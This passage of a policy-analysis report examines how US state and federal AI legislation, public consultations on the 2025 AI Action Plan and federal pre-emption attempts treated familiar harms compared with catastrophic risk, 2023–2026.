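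JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Pritzker described Illinois in familiar terms, as a national leader in "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth". But the law's audit requirement fits poorly with the selection explanation. California legislators had dropped audits to satisfy opponents in September 2025, and Illinois legislators adopted them almost unanimously less than a year later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in the country. Legislators postponed it until 2028 and applied it only to the largest developers, so they may still have had costs in mind. Even so, Illinois accepted a provision that had been too expensive for California, though politicians in both states used the same language.

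The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Federal politicians have tried to override such laws but have also drawn on them for a federal bill.

### Colorado's retreat on discrimination

Colorado, by comparison, passed a demanding law about a familiar harm. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205, often called the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Deployers also needed risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments.

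Polis signed the law with "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and legislators tried to amend it in a regular and a special session in 2025. They postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block enforcement, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The attorney general then said he would not enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On 14 May Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, so the original law never took effect.

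Colorado's new law keeps duties to disclose information and retain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026), the legislature dropped the duty of care and the annual assessments after critics said they would stifle innovation. The replacement does not mention algorithmic discrimination (CFO Dive, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he might have been a little ahead of his time.

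The same few years therefore produced all four combinations of subject and duty:

| | Mainly disclosure | Duties of care or limits on release |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | California's training-data law: signed | Colorado's 2024 law: signed, then replaced before it took effect |
| Catastrophic risk | California's SB 53: signed | California's SB 1047: vetoed |

In the table, how much a law required predicts its outcome better than the kind of harm it addressed. Disclosure laws survived for both kinds of harm, and more demanding laws did not. This supports the selection explanation and suggests that catastrophic risk was not at a special disadvantage. It may even have had one advantage, because the frontier laws place their main duties on a few rich companies, some of which already published safety frameworks, while Colorado's law affected any employer, lender or landlord that used AI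 for important decisions.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and Colorado's legislators were also responding to pressure from outside the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and to the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. Colorado also risked losing the lawsuit. Money and federal power may have decided the outcome, and legislators may have used the innovation argument as a respectable justification.

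### What state committees left out

Many states asked committees to study AI before drafting bills, and the committees' reports show how officials described the subject at that stage. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up such committees in their legislative or executive branches. They analysed the reports of all 18 that had published one, mostly between 2023 and 2025.

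Fifteen of the 18 committees gave responsible governance as a motive, and 11 gave economic growth. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how deeply it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in each of nine areas. For government services, benefits received 30 of a possible 36 points and risks received 21. For health, the scores were 23 and 17. No report mentioned risks from AI in agriculture. The difference between benefit and risk scores across all areas was statistically significant.

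The researchers then compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents.

| Risk | Share of documents in the repository | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |

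The 16 per cent figure represents three reports, though one passage in the paper gives 13 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because the repository's compilers chose documents meant to classify AI risks, while many committees had the narrower task of advising on the state's own use of AI. Still, misalignment is absent from all 18 official reports, which is the clearest evidence for exclusion in the American states.

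Industry had a large role in this work. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry, government and academic voices were central in most states, and that few came from labour or community organisations. They do not give such counts for every committee, and a list of participants does not show whose advice shaped the text.

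Committees also rarely considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. They described AI as inevitable and urged states to act quickly. New Jersey's committee considered waiting until people understood generative AI better, but rejected the idea because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". The innovation frame thus narrowed the choice to how a state should adopt AI. A committee that never considers whether to slow down comes close to Bachrach and Baratz's non-decision, although its members may have thought that one state could not affect the pace of a global technology.

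California and Illinois, both in the sample, later passed laws on frontier models even though their reports from 2023 and 2024 did not mention AI pursuing its own goals. In California, Wiener and the advocacy groups that sponsored his bills brought the subject to the legislature. One of those bills, SB 1047, was before the Senate within four months of the state's report on generative AI.

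## Public consultations on AI and what governments did with them, 2023–2025

Anyone can reply to a public consultation, whereas most state committees chose whom to hear from. The responses therefore show which risks people raised before officials decided what to do about them. In early 2025 the US government asked the public for comments to use in writing its AI Action Plan. It published the comments, and the plan came out that summer, so researchers can compare the two.

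### What the White House asked

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which withdrew policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write a plan for doing so.

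The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sought ideas for an AI plan through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), published on 6 February. Officials wrote that the plan would ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", and that Biden's order had hampered companies' ability to innovate. In Entman's terms, the government had named a problem, a cause and a remedy before anyone replied.

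The list of suggested topics was much broader than this introduction, with about 20 entries that included data privacy, intellectual property, safety standards and "risks". Respondents could also raise any other relevant subject. Officials therefore did not exclude catastrophic risk at this stage, whereas the European Commission arguably had in its 2020 questionnaire. But the officials asked for "concrete AI policy actions" in no more than 15 pages, which suited organisations with policy staff.

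The stated purpose probably influenced how people wrote. In *Request for Information*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy advised commenters to read the notice carefully and understand what information officials wanted. A group that followed this advice had good reason to argue that addressing its concerns would support American leadership, whatever it thought of that goal. Innovation language in the responses is therefore weak evidence of what respondents believed.

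### Ten thousand responses

Paul McCartney, Sam Altman and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were among those who wrote or co-signed submissions on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025). NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, published 10,068 of them in *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request.

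About 755 of the comments released by the White House came from companies, non-profits, state and local governments, professional bodies and academics, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom raised the risk that AI training infringes copyright, so copyright appeared in roughly nine out of ten comments. The White House's announcement of the release gave chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research as examples of the comments' topics, but did not mention copyright.

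Organisations had more varied concerns. The table compares three AI developers, a publishers' association and a safety group, using a thematic summary by the online journal Just Security and Lima-Strong's summary in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025). A dash means that neither summary mentions a position, though the submission itself may contain one.

| Respondent | Copyright | Privacy | Catastrophic risk |
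|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Let models keep learning from copyrighted material | — | A voluntary partnership with government on national security, and pre-emption of state bills such as SB 1047 |
| Google | Protect fair use and access to training data | One national approach instead of differing state laws | Joint work with government to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but no forced disclosure of trade secrets |
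| Anthropic | — | — | Federal testing of models for national security risks, with a stronger AI Safety Institute |
| News/Media Alliance | Voluntary licensing, and disclosure when developers train on copyrighted work | — | — |
| Center for AI Policy | — | — | A clear definition of frontier AI, and emergency exercises in which developers respond to simulated attacks |

Fair use is the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI called applying it to AI a "matter of national security", arguing that Chinese competitors could use copyrighted material freely. The News/Media Alliance also used arguments likely to appeal to this administration, asking for free-market licensing and warning that large technology companies would shut out competitors. Both sides of the copyright dispute thus presented their positions as good for American strength or markets.

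Groups worried about catastrophe did much the same. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) warned under the heading "National Security" that frontier models would probably be able to design devastating cyberattacks or synthesise deadly pathogens within a few years. Anthropic also stressed biological and cyber weapons. These are misuse risks, which fit a security frame. The request closest to misalignment in Lima-Strong's summaries came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wanted federal oversight of "safety protocols for advanced AI design and development".

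In their study of the submissions, Carvão and colleagues found that the private sector broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, while civil society put more emphasis on trust, accountability and reducing risk. But they also found the private sector "far from monolithic". Anthropic's request for a stronger testing institute, for example, was closer to what safety groups wanted than to Google's warnings about disclosure.

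### What reached the plan

The White House published its AI plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP's analysts compared it with the 755 submissions from organisations and found that it included several popular requests, such as AI education, energy for data centres, and collaboration between government and business. It omitted three others: guidance on copyright, federal privacy legislation, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

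Officials also included ideas that few organisations had requested. For example, they gave high priority to opposing "woke AI" and planned to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together, to compare comments from different types of commenter with the final plan. It concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's priorities and represented individuals' concerns less well.

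*America's AI Action Plan* still includes research relevant to misalignment, with one section on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" and another on building an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Interpretability research aims to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, control research to keep a system within limits set by people, and robustness research to make it reliable under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The plan assigns a programme on all three to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

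The justification was military, with officials citing the difficulty of using unpredictable AI systems in high-stakes national security work, according to Georgetown University's CSET. Military leaders who cannot predict what a system will do have a practical reason to fund research on controlling it, even if they are unfamiliar with the concept of misalignment. Framing AI as a security issue can therefore lead to some work on misalignment, although it usually draws more attention to misuse.

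Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. ARI described the research as central to the plan, while IAPP's analysts counted it among "slight nods" towards guardrails. ARI had lobbied for action on these dangers, so it had an interest in finding a success. The two readings are compatible, because the plan promised research without placing safety duties on developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government and not to private companies. The plan also has no legal force of its own.

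### Does the most-voiced harm get regulated?

The Action Plan is a clear counterexample to the simple theory that governments regulate the harm most people complain about. About nine in ten responses raised copyright, but the plan did not mention it. The plan did give a section to research on controlling AI, which far fewer people must have asked for, since individuals wrote overwhelmingly about copyright.

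Some creators' organisations did not ask for new copyright law. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, wanted the courts to settle disputes about AI training, and the News/Media Alliance argued that intellectual property law "does not require revision". Both wanted disclosure of copyrighted training material but did not get it. OpenAI and Google did not get a written endorsement of fair use in the plan either. Trump sided with them only in his speech announcing the plan, when he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation.

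Industry did not get everything it wanted on privacy. Google supported a national approach, and NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked for a federal privacy law that would override state laws. Many other organisations also wanted federal legislation. The plan included none, partly because officials had left all proposals for Congress out of the document. That decision may explain the omission better than hostility to privacy does.

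The plan also did not regulate catastrophic risk. The government could support the control and evaluation work without imposing costs on developers, whereas guardrails for high-risk uses would have imposed some. The selection explanation predicts this difference. The exclusion explanation fits less well, because officials committed to removing barriers to innovation still supported research on loss of control.

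But party control could also explain this result. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting duties before the consultation opened, and his officials were unlikely to restore them whatever the public wrote. They may also have chosen the research for military reasons without weighing its cost to companies. The Federation of American Scientists noted that parts of the research agenda echoed earlier proposals, so their inclusion does not show that the consultation changed anyone's mind. Only internal drafts or officials' testimony could settle this.

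### Who supplies the evidence?

Companies might influence officials through comments even when other commenters outnumber them, because companies know more about the technology. In one version of this, which scholars call "information capture," a regulated industry submits so much technical material that it gains control over the decision. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in comments sent to US federal agencies.

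Researchers collected comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI, which are the official files for proposed rules or requests for information. They kept only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, and ended up with 2,664 substantial comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

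| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times as many |
| Government body | 2.15 times as many |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times as many |
| Individual | 0.62 times as many |

Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited legal and government sources much more often than individual firms, which suggests that companies may leave the formal argument to their associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support for information capture.

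That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. Counting citations does not measure their quality, and a company's unpublished test results may matter more to an official than 20 footnotes. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators paid attention to them. They suggest that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options, but a campaigner can cite many sources that all support one option. One of their main regressions covers only 26 dockets instead of 40.

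The study did find a different kind of concentration, with 38 organisations, about 5 per cent of the commenters in that part of the analysis, accounting for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work. These included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. An official who reads many well-referenced submissions may therefore be seeing evidence produced by a small group of organisations. The study does not divide the evidence by type of risk, so it cannot show whether warnings about catastrophe had better support than complaints about copyright or privacy.

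### What each group writes about

For a wider comparison, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. It used language models to extract individual claims and assign each one a main concern. The table shows, for several groups, the percentage of claims assigned to each concern.

| Commenter | Economic costs | Legal authority | Public health | Safety | Environment |
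|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Law firms | 13 | 67 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Labour unions | 30 | 3 | 5 | 39 | 1 |
| Advocacy groups | 10 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 44 |
| Individuals | 7 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 35 |

In this dataset, "safety" means accidents, dangers to workers and injuries from products, so the results don't show that unions care most about AI safety and individuals hardly at all. One example is a comment supporting a ban on devices that give electric shocks to people who harm themselves. The dataset covers federal rulemaking in general, from fishing limits to aircraft repairs, and it contains no comments from the National Science Foundation, which published the Action Plan request.

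The analysis has no category for catastrophic risk. A warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen might count as safety, health or national security, which the published comparison groups under "other". Each claim also gets only one label, so secondary concerns are lost. A human checker agreed with 97 of the 102 machine labels they could judge, across 11 steps of the analysis, but even accurate labels cannot identify catastrophic risk without a category for it.

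The study is still useful as a baseline. Industry writes mainly about costs whatever the subject, so the same emphasis in comments on AI does not show that AI policy is framed around innovation more than other policy is.

Spangher and colleagues also found that commenters can influence rules. They used a language model to assess a sample of 1,000 pairs of comments and final provisions. By this assessment, agencies adopted a commenter's wording in 11 per cent of cases where they modified a provision and 26 per cent where they added one. Courts expect agencies to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, but in the Action Plan consultation officials promised only to consider comments, so we can infer little about the plan from these figures.

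### Australia, Colombia and open model weights

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined whether governments listened when they consulted specifically about AI. They studied an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, a Colombian road map for ethical AI, and a US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) inquiry into open model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable equipment can run or alter the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

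| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation period | June–August 2023 | February–March 2024 | Nine days in January and February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 36% of those published | 74% | 1% |
| From universities and other research bodies | 15% of those published | 8% | 58% |
| From companies | 24% of those published | 9% | 25% |
| Official account of how comments were used | Detailed interim response | Few specifics | General statement that comments had improved the text |

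Aaronson and Moreno assessed how each government publicised its consultation, what background it provided, who replied and whether officials showed they had used the replies. They rated all three governments as having informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none as responsive. In Colombia, officials published the final road map six days after comments closed, with its structure and content largely unchanged. When Moreno wrote to the ministry, it replied that a technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions.

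Aaronson and Moreno conclude that Australian officials did not really change policy in response to the comments, which seems harsh. By their own account, officials held roundtables and a virtual town hall, cited individual submissions in their response, and set up a temporary expert group to design AI guardrails after respondents had asked for specialised oversight. The standard is demanding and hard to apply, because a government that already agrees with most respondents has nothing to change.

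Aaronson and Moreno's method depends on what governments publish, but an official may use a comment without crediting it, or credit one that merely supports a decision already made. They also chose these countries partly because those countries had published comments, so more secretive governments might look worse. They counted who replied, but not how often respondents mentioned catastrophic risk. The three cases show that consulting people does not guarantee that they influence policy, but not whether officials neglected catastrophic risk more than other risks.

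### How counting changes the result

The American inquiry into open weights had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused by the number and detail of the questions. Someone who skips a question about loss of control may consider the danger unimportant, lack the knowledge to answer, or have run out of time. Narrow questions also limit what responses can show. Britain's consultation on copyright and AI, for example, could reveal strong feelings about copyright but was not designed to measure concern about catastrophe.

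Researchers also choose which comments to analyze. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 because they were less than two pages long. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of these, and most of the rest were form letters. They also removed longer duplicates and near-duplicates. Their published example is a pair of letters from a copyright campaign, one by an animation artist and the other by the owner of a small business that serves entertainment companies. Both letters complain in almost identical words about AI companies using their work without consent or payment.

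These exclusions make sense in a study of evidence, because repeated letters add no new sources and earlier research found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. But they would be a serious mistake in a study of public concern. Spangher and colleagues faced the same problem with a campaign about national monuments, in which about 98,000 people sent substantially the same letter. Their method groups such letters and counts each group once.

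The main concerns in the Action Plan consultation depend on what is counted. If people are counted, copyright dominated. Counting only organisations excludes more than 90 per cent of the responses and leaves a broad mixture of requests about energy, education, privacy and guardrails, with copyright still prominent. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead built a searchable database of policy recommendations, which it describes as a way to find and prioritise good ideas. Such a database can list a detailed proposal from one safety group alongside a demand made by thousands of artists.

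Filters of this kind may make catastrophic risk more visible rather than hide it, because specialist groups tend to write long, original submissions with many references. But the filters exclude a frightened member of the public who sends one paragraph about human extinction, just as they exclude the artists. The same comments can therefore make catastrophic risk look either neglected by the public or prominent among informed respondents, depending on the method.

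*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a sensible compromise for agencies that use AI to sort comments. The agencies would treat form letters as a sign of how much the public cares about an issue, but not as independent technical evidence, and would disclose the weight they gave each kind of comment. Readers could then see whether officials had rejected a popular concern, a well-supported one, or both.

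## The attempt to override US state AI laws and the exemptions it produced, 2025–2026

In its response to the Action Plan consultation, OpenAI asked the federal government to pre-empt state bills such as SB 1047. Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a much broader version that would stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, although Congress had passed no general AI law to replace them.

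### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee took up the ban in a 26-hour session starting on 13 May. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech" and tried to delete it, but lost 24 to 29, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. The Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the language came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and members of the House AI task force. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, complained that Congress had enacted none of the bipartisan task force's proposals, and blamed technology lobbying.

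*Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the revised House text, in which the ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The text exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it, as well as generally applicable laws, meaning those not written specifically for AI. This turned the innovation-versus-protection frame into a legal test, because a state could pass AI-specific laws to help the industry but not to restrain it.

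Republicans also exempted laws with criminal penalties before the bill left the House. A committee spokesperson said they had consulted consumer protection groups and that the change would help states act against child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exemption would not have protected a law like California's SB 53, which relies on civil penalties. The House passed the whole budget bill 215 to 214, but it was mainly about taxes and spending, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI.

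### Five years, with exceptions

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits these bills to provisions on spending and revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal money. His first version would have excluded states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband programme. A revised version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought the new wording still put the whole broadband programme at risk.

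Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the ban from the start. Her state has a large music industry, and its ELVIS Act protects performers from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on some subjects. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* quotes the exemption clause, which named laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But states could enforce these laws only if the laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

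Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that evening that this condition would probably undo the exemptions. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. Arnold and Bullock thought that a comma before the condition strongly suggested it applied to more than common law, the judge-made law mentioned at the end of the clause. One could argue that it applied only to common law, and companies could have taken the question to court. The R Street Institute, in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, defended the deal by arguing that generally applicable laws were already exempt and the new list only gave examples. If so, children and performers gained clearer wording but little new protection.

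The condition is unusually direct evidence for the selection explanation, because it would have let states protect people only where doing so placed little burden on AI.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day. She called the language unacceptable because it gave states less room to protect children than the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill she had sponsored, according to News From The States' *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's vote-a-rama*. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to strike section 40012. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, added her name on 30 June. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July.

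Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote against removing the ban, so even Cruz, who had proposed it, voted to remove it. In Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, Cruz says the deal "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier and blames "outside interests" for its failure. Mike Rounds, another Republican who had favoured the ban, called the final text "simply not workable". The vote came after the deal had collapsed, so the Senate's opposition to pre-emption was much weaker than the vote suggests.

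### The harms that opponents named

After the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn said the ban could have let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). Seventeen Republican governors (2025) had written to congressional leaders in similar terms on 27 June. They warned of "the misuse of artificial intelligence", but their examples were sexual images of real people, likenesses used without consent, copyright, and chatbots that do not disclose that they are machines. They did not mention weapons or loss of control.

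In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Cantwell's office published statements against the Blackburn–Cruz deal from 23 organisations, coalitions and commentators. The table counts the harms they mentioned, which ranged from none to several per statement.

| Harm or group mentioned | Statements, out of 23 |
|---|---|
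| Children or young people | 8 |
| Consumers, including fraud and robocalls | 4 |
| Musicians and other creators | 4 |
| Workers | 3 |
| Vehicle and transport safety | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Privacy and personal data | 2 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 |

Cantwell's office chose these statements, and most of them responded to a deal about children and performers. Her list of threatened laws was much broader, including laws on rent-setting software and election deepfakes, and the privacy laws of 17 states that let people opt out of automated profiling. It included no law on catastrophic risk, partly because no state had yet enacted one for frontier models. But it did include some pending bills, such as a New York proposal on chatbots and suicide, while omitting New York's RAISE Act, which the state's legislature had passed that same month.

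Some opponents did worry about catastrophe. Earlier that year, ARI had warned the White House about pathogens and cyberattacks. In June, it cited children's safety laws and the ELVIS Act in arguing against the deal. It also helped organise a letter from 260 state lawmakers, of whom 130 were Republicans and 129 Democrats. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, the lawmakers wrote about online threats to young people, scams against older people, and difficulties for workers and creators. ARI probably emphasised the harms most likely to persuade Republican senators. If so, the letters show which arguments advocates expected to work, and they understate how many people opposed the ban because of catastrophic risk.

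One official, the California Attorney General, did make the argument openly. In November 2025, when Congress was considering another ban, he defended his state's new rules for frontier models as a guard against "AI-induced catastrophic harms". He also signed a joint letter from 36 attorneys general, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) summarises as a warning about scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions, especially for children and older people. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general wrote about parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose after using social media and chatbots. He said he would accept pre-emption by a strong federal law.

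Polling does little to show which AI risks the public wants regulated. A letter from members of Congress (Matsui, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security". People worried only about stolen data could have agreed with that, and so could people worried about extinction.

### From a leaked draft to an executive order

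In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill, and President Trump supported the idea. A draft executive order on state AI laws leaked the same month. The draft called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, according to the text in *Rumored Trump EO*. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that it also blamed such laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

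The draft is rare direct evidence about motive. Its writers had noticed a law on catastrophic risk and objected to it as a threat to innovation, whereas those who wrote many earlier documents seem to have overlooked the risk.

Congress again failed to pass a ban, and Trump signed the order on 11 December. The final text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), still criticises Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but no longer mentions California or catastrophic risk. It also contains exemptions that were not in the leaked draft. Trump told his advisers to prepare a proposal for federal legislation, but not to recommend overriding state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on states' own purchase and use of AI. They could exempt other subjects later. Gibson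 Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) attributes these exemptions to intense pressure from Republican states such as Florida.

The exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. These parts contain no exemption for child safety.

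Reporting laws such as SB 53 were still at risk even without the hostile passage. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. This counts against a simple version of the selection explanation, because the mild duties that helped SB 53 pass in California did not get it a federal exemption.

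### Two proposals in March 2026

Blackburn responded to the order with a federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she outlined in December and released as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) describes a very broad proposal that combines existing bills on children's online safety, digital replicas and training data. Under the draft, copying protected works without permission to train AI would not be fair use. AI developers would have a duty to reduce foreseeable harms, and people could sue them. The federal government would also evaluate advanced systems above certain thresholds of capability, scale or risk.

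This last provision complicates the contrast between familiar harms and frontier risks. In June 2025 Blackburn had negotiated exemptions for children and performers, but her draft of a complete federal law also included oversight of the most capable models. Someone has to defend a particular state law to get it exempted, while the author of a federal law can add frontier models to a long list of subjects. Manatt thought the draft was unlikely to advance in its existing form.

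Two days later, the White House released its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. It wanted AI services to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if children were likely to use them. It also suggested a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas, and collective licensing through which creators could negotiate payment. It said it believed training on copyrighted works was lawful but wanted the courts to decide. Copyright is already largely federal law, so creators needed federal action more than an exemption for state laws.

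The framework would override state laws that placed "undue burdens" on AI, but states could still enforce general laws that protected children and consumers or prevented fraud. This protects children less than the December order did. In that order, Trump told his advisers to spare state AI laws on child safety, but the framework would spare only generally applicable laws. A state law written specifically for companion chatbots might therefore lose its exemption. Arnold and Bullock had doubted the Blackburn–Cruz exemptions for much the same reason.

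Officials proposed that national security agencies should have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do, and should consult developers when planning for any concerns. But the proposal would bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. The first ban would probably cover most state rules on loss of control, and the second would cover much of the liability for misuse.

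In the table, "general laws" means laws not written specifically for AI. The December column shows what Trump's advisers had to leave out of their proposal to Congress.

| State laws on | House text, May 2025 | Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 2025 | Executive order, December 2025 | White House framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Criminal and general laws only | Named, subject to the burden test | Exempt | General laws only |
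| Performers' voices and likenesses | Criminal and general laws only | Named, subject to the burden test | Not named | Not named, but a federal right suggested |
| Fraud and consumer protection | Criminal and general laws only | Deceptive practices named, subject to the burden test | Not named | General laws only |
| Privacy and algorithmic discrimination | No special exemption | No special exemption | Not named, and Colorado's discrimination law criticised | No special exemption |
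| Siting of data centres | No special exemption | No special exemption | Exempt, apart from general permitting reforms | Zoning laws exempt |
| The state's own use of AI | No special exemption | No special exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Catastrophic risk from frontier models | No special exemption | No special exemption | Not named | Not exempt, and states barred from regulating development |

### Who wins an exemption

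The exemptions covered children in some form at every step but never covered catastrophic risk. This is probably because a broad proposal threatens many groups at once, and its sponsors then offer exemptions to the opponents whose votes they need. Parents and musicians can point to people who have been harmed and to state laws that protect them, so the sponsors know what to offer. Misalignment has no identifiable victims yet, so sponsors have less reason to offer an exemption for it.

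Each exemption also makes the coalition against pre-emption smaller. If Blackburn and the children's groups had accepted the June deal, and Cruz was right that it would have passed, states that took the federal money could not have enforced laws like SB 53 for five years. California's legislators passed SB 53 that September, after the ban had failed. Supporters of frontier laws therefore benefited because Cruz's exemptions were too weak to satisfy people who were mostly worried about something else. They may need the same luck again, since by June 2026 state lawmakers were writing to Congress about another proposed override, which would last three years under the draft Great American AI Act.

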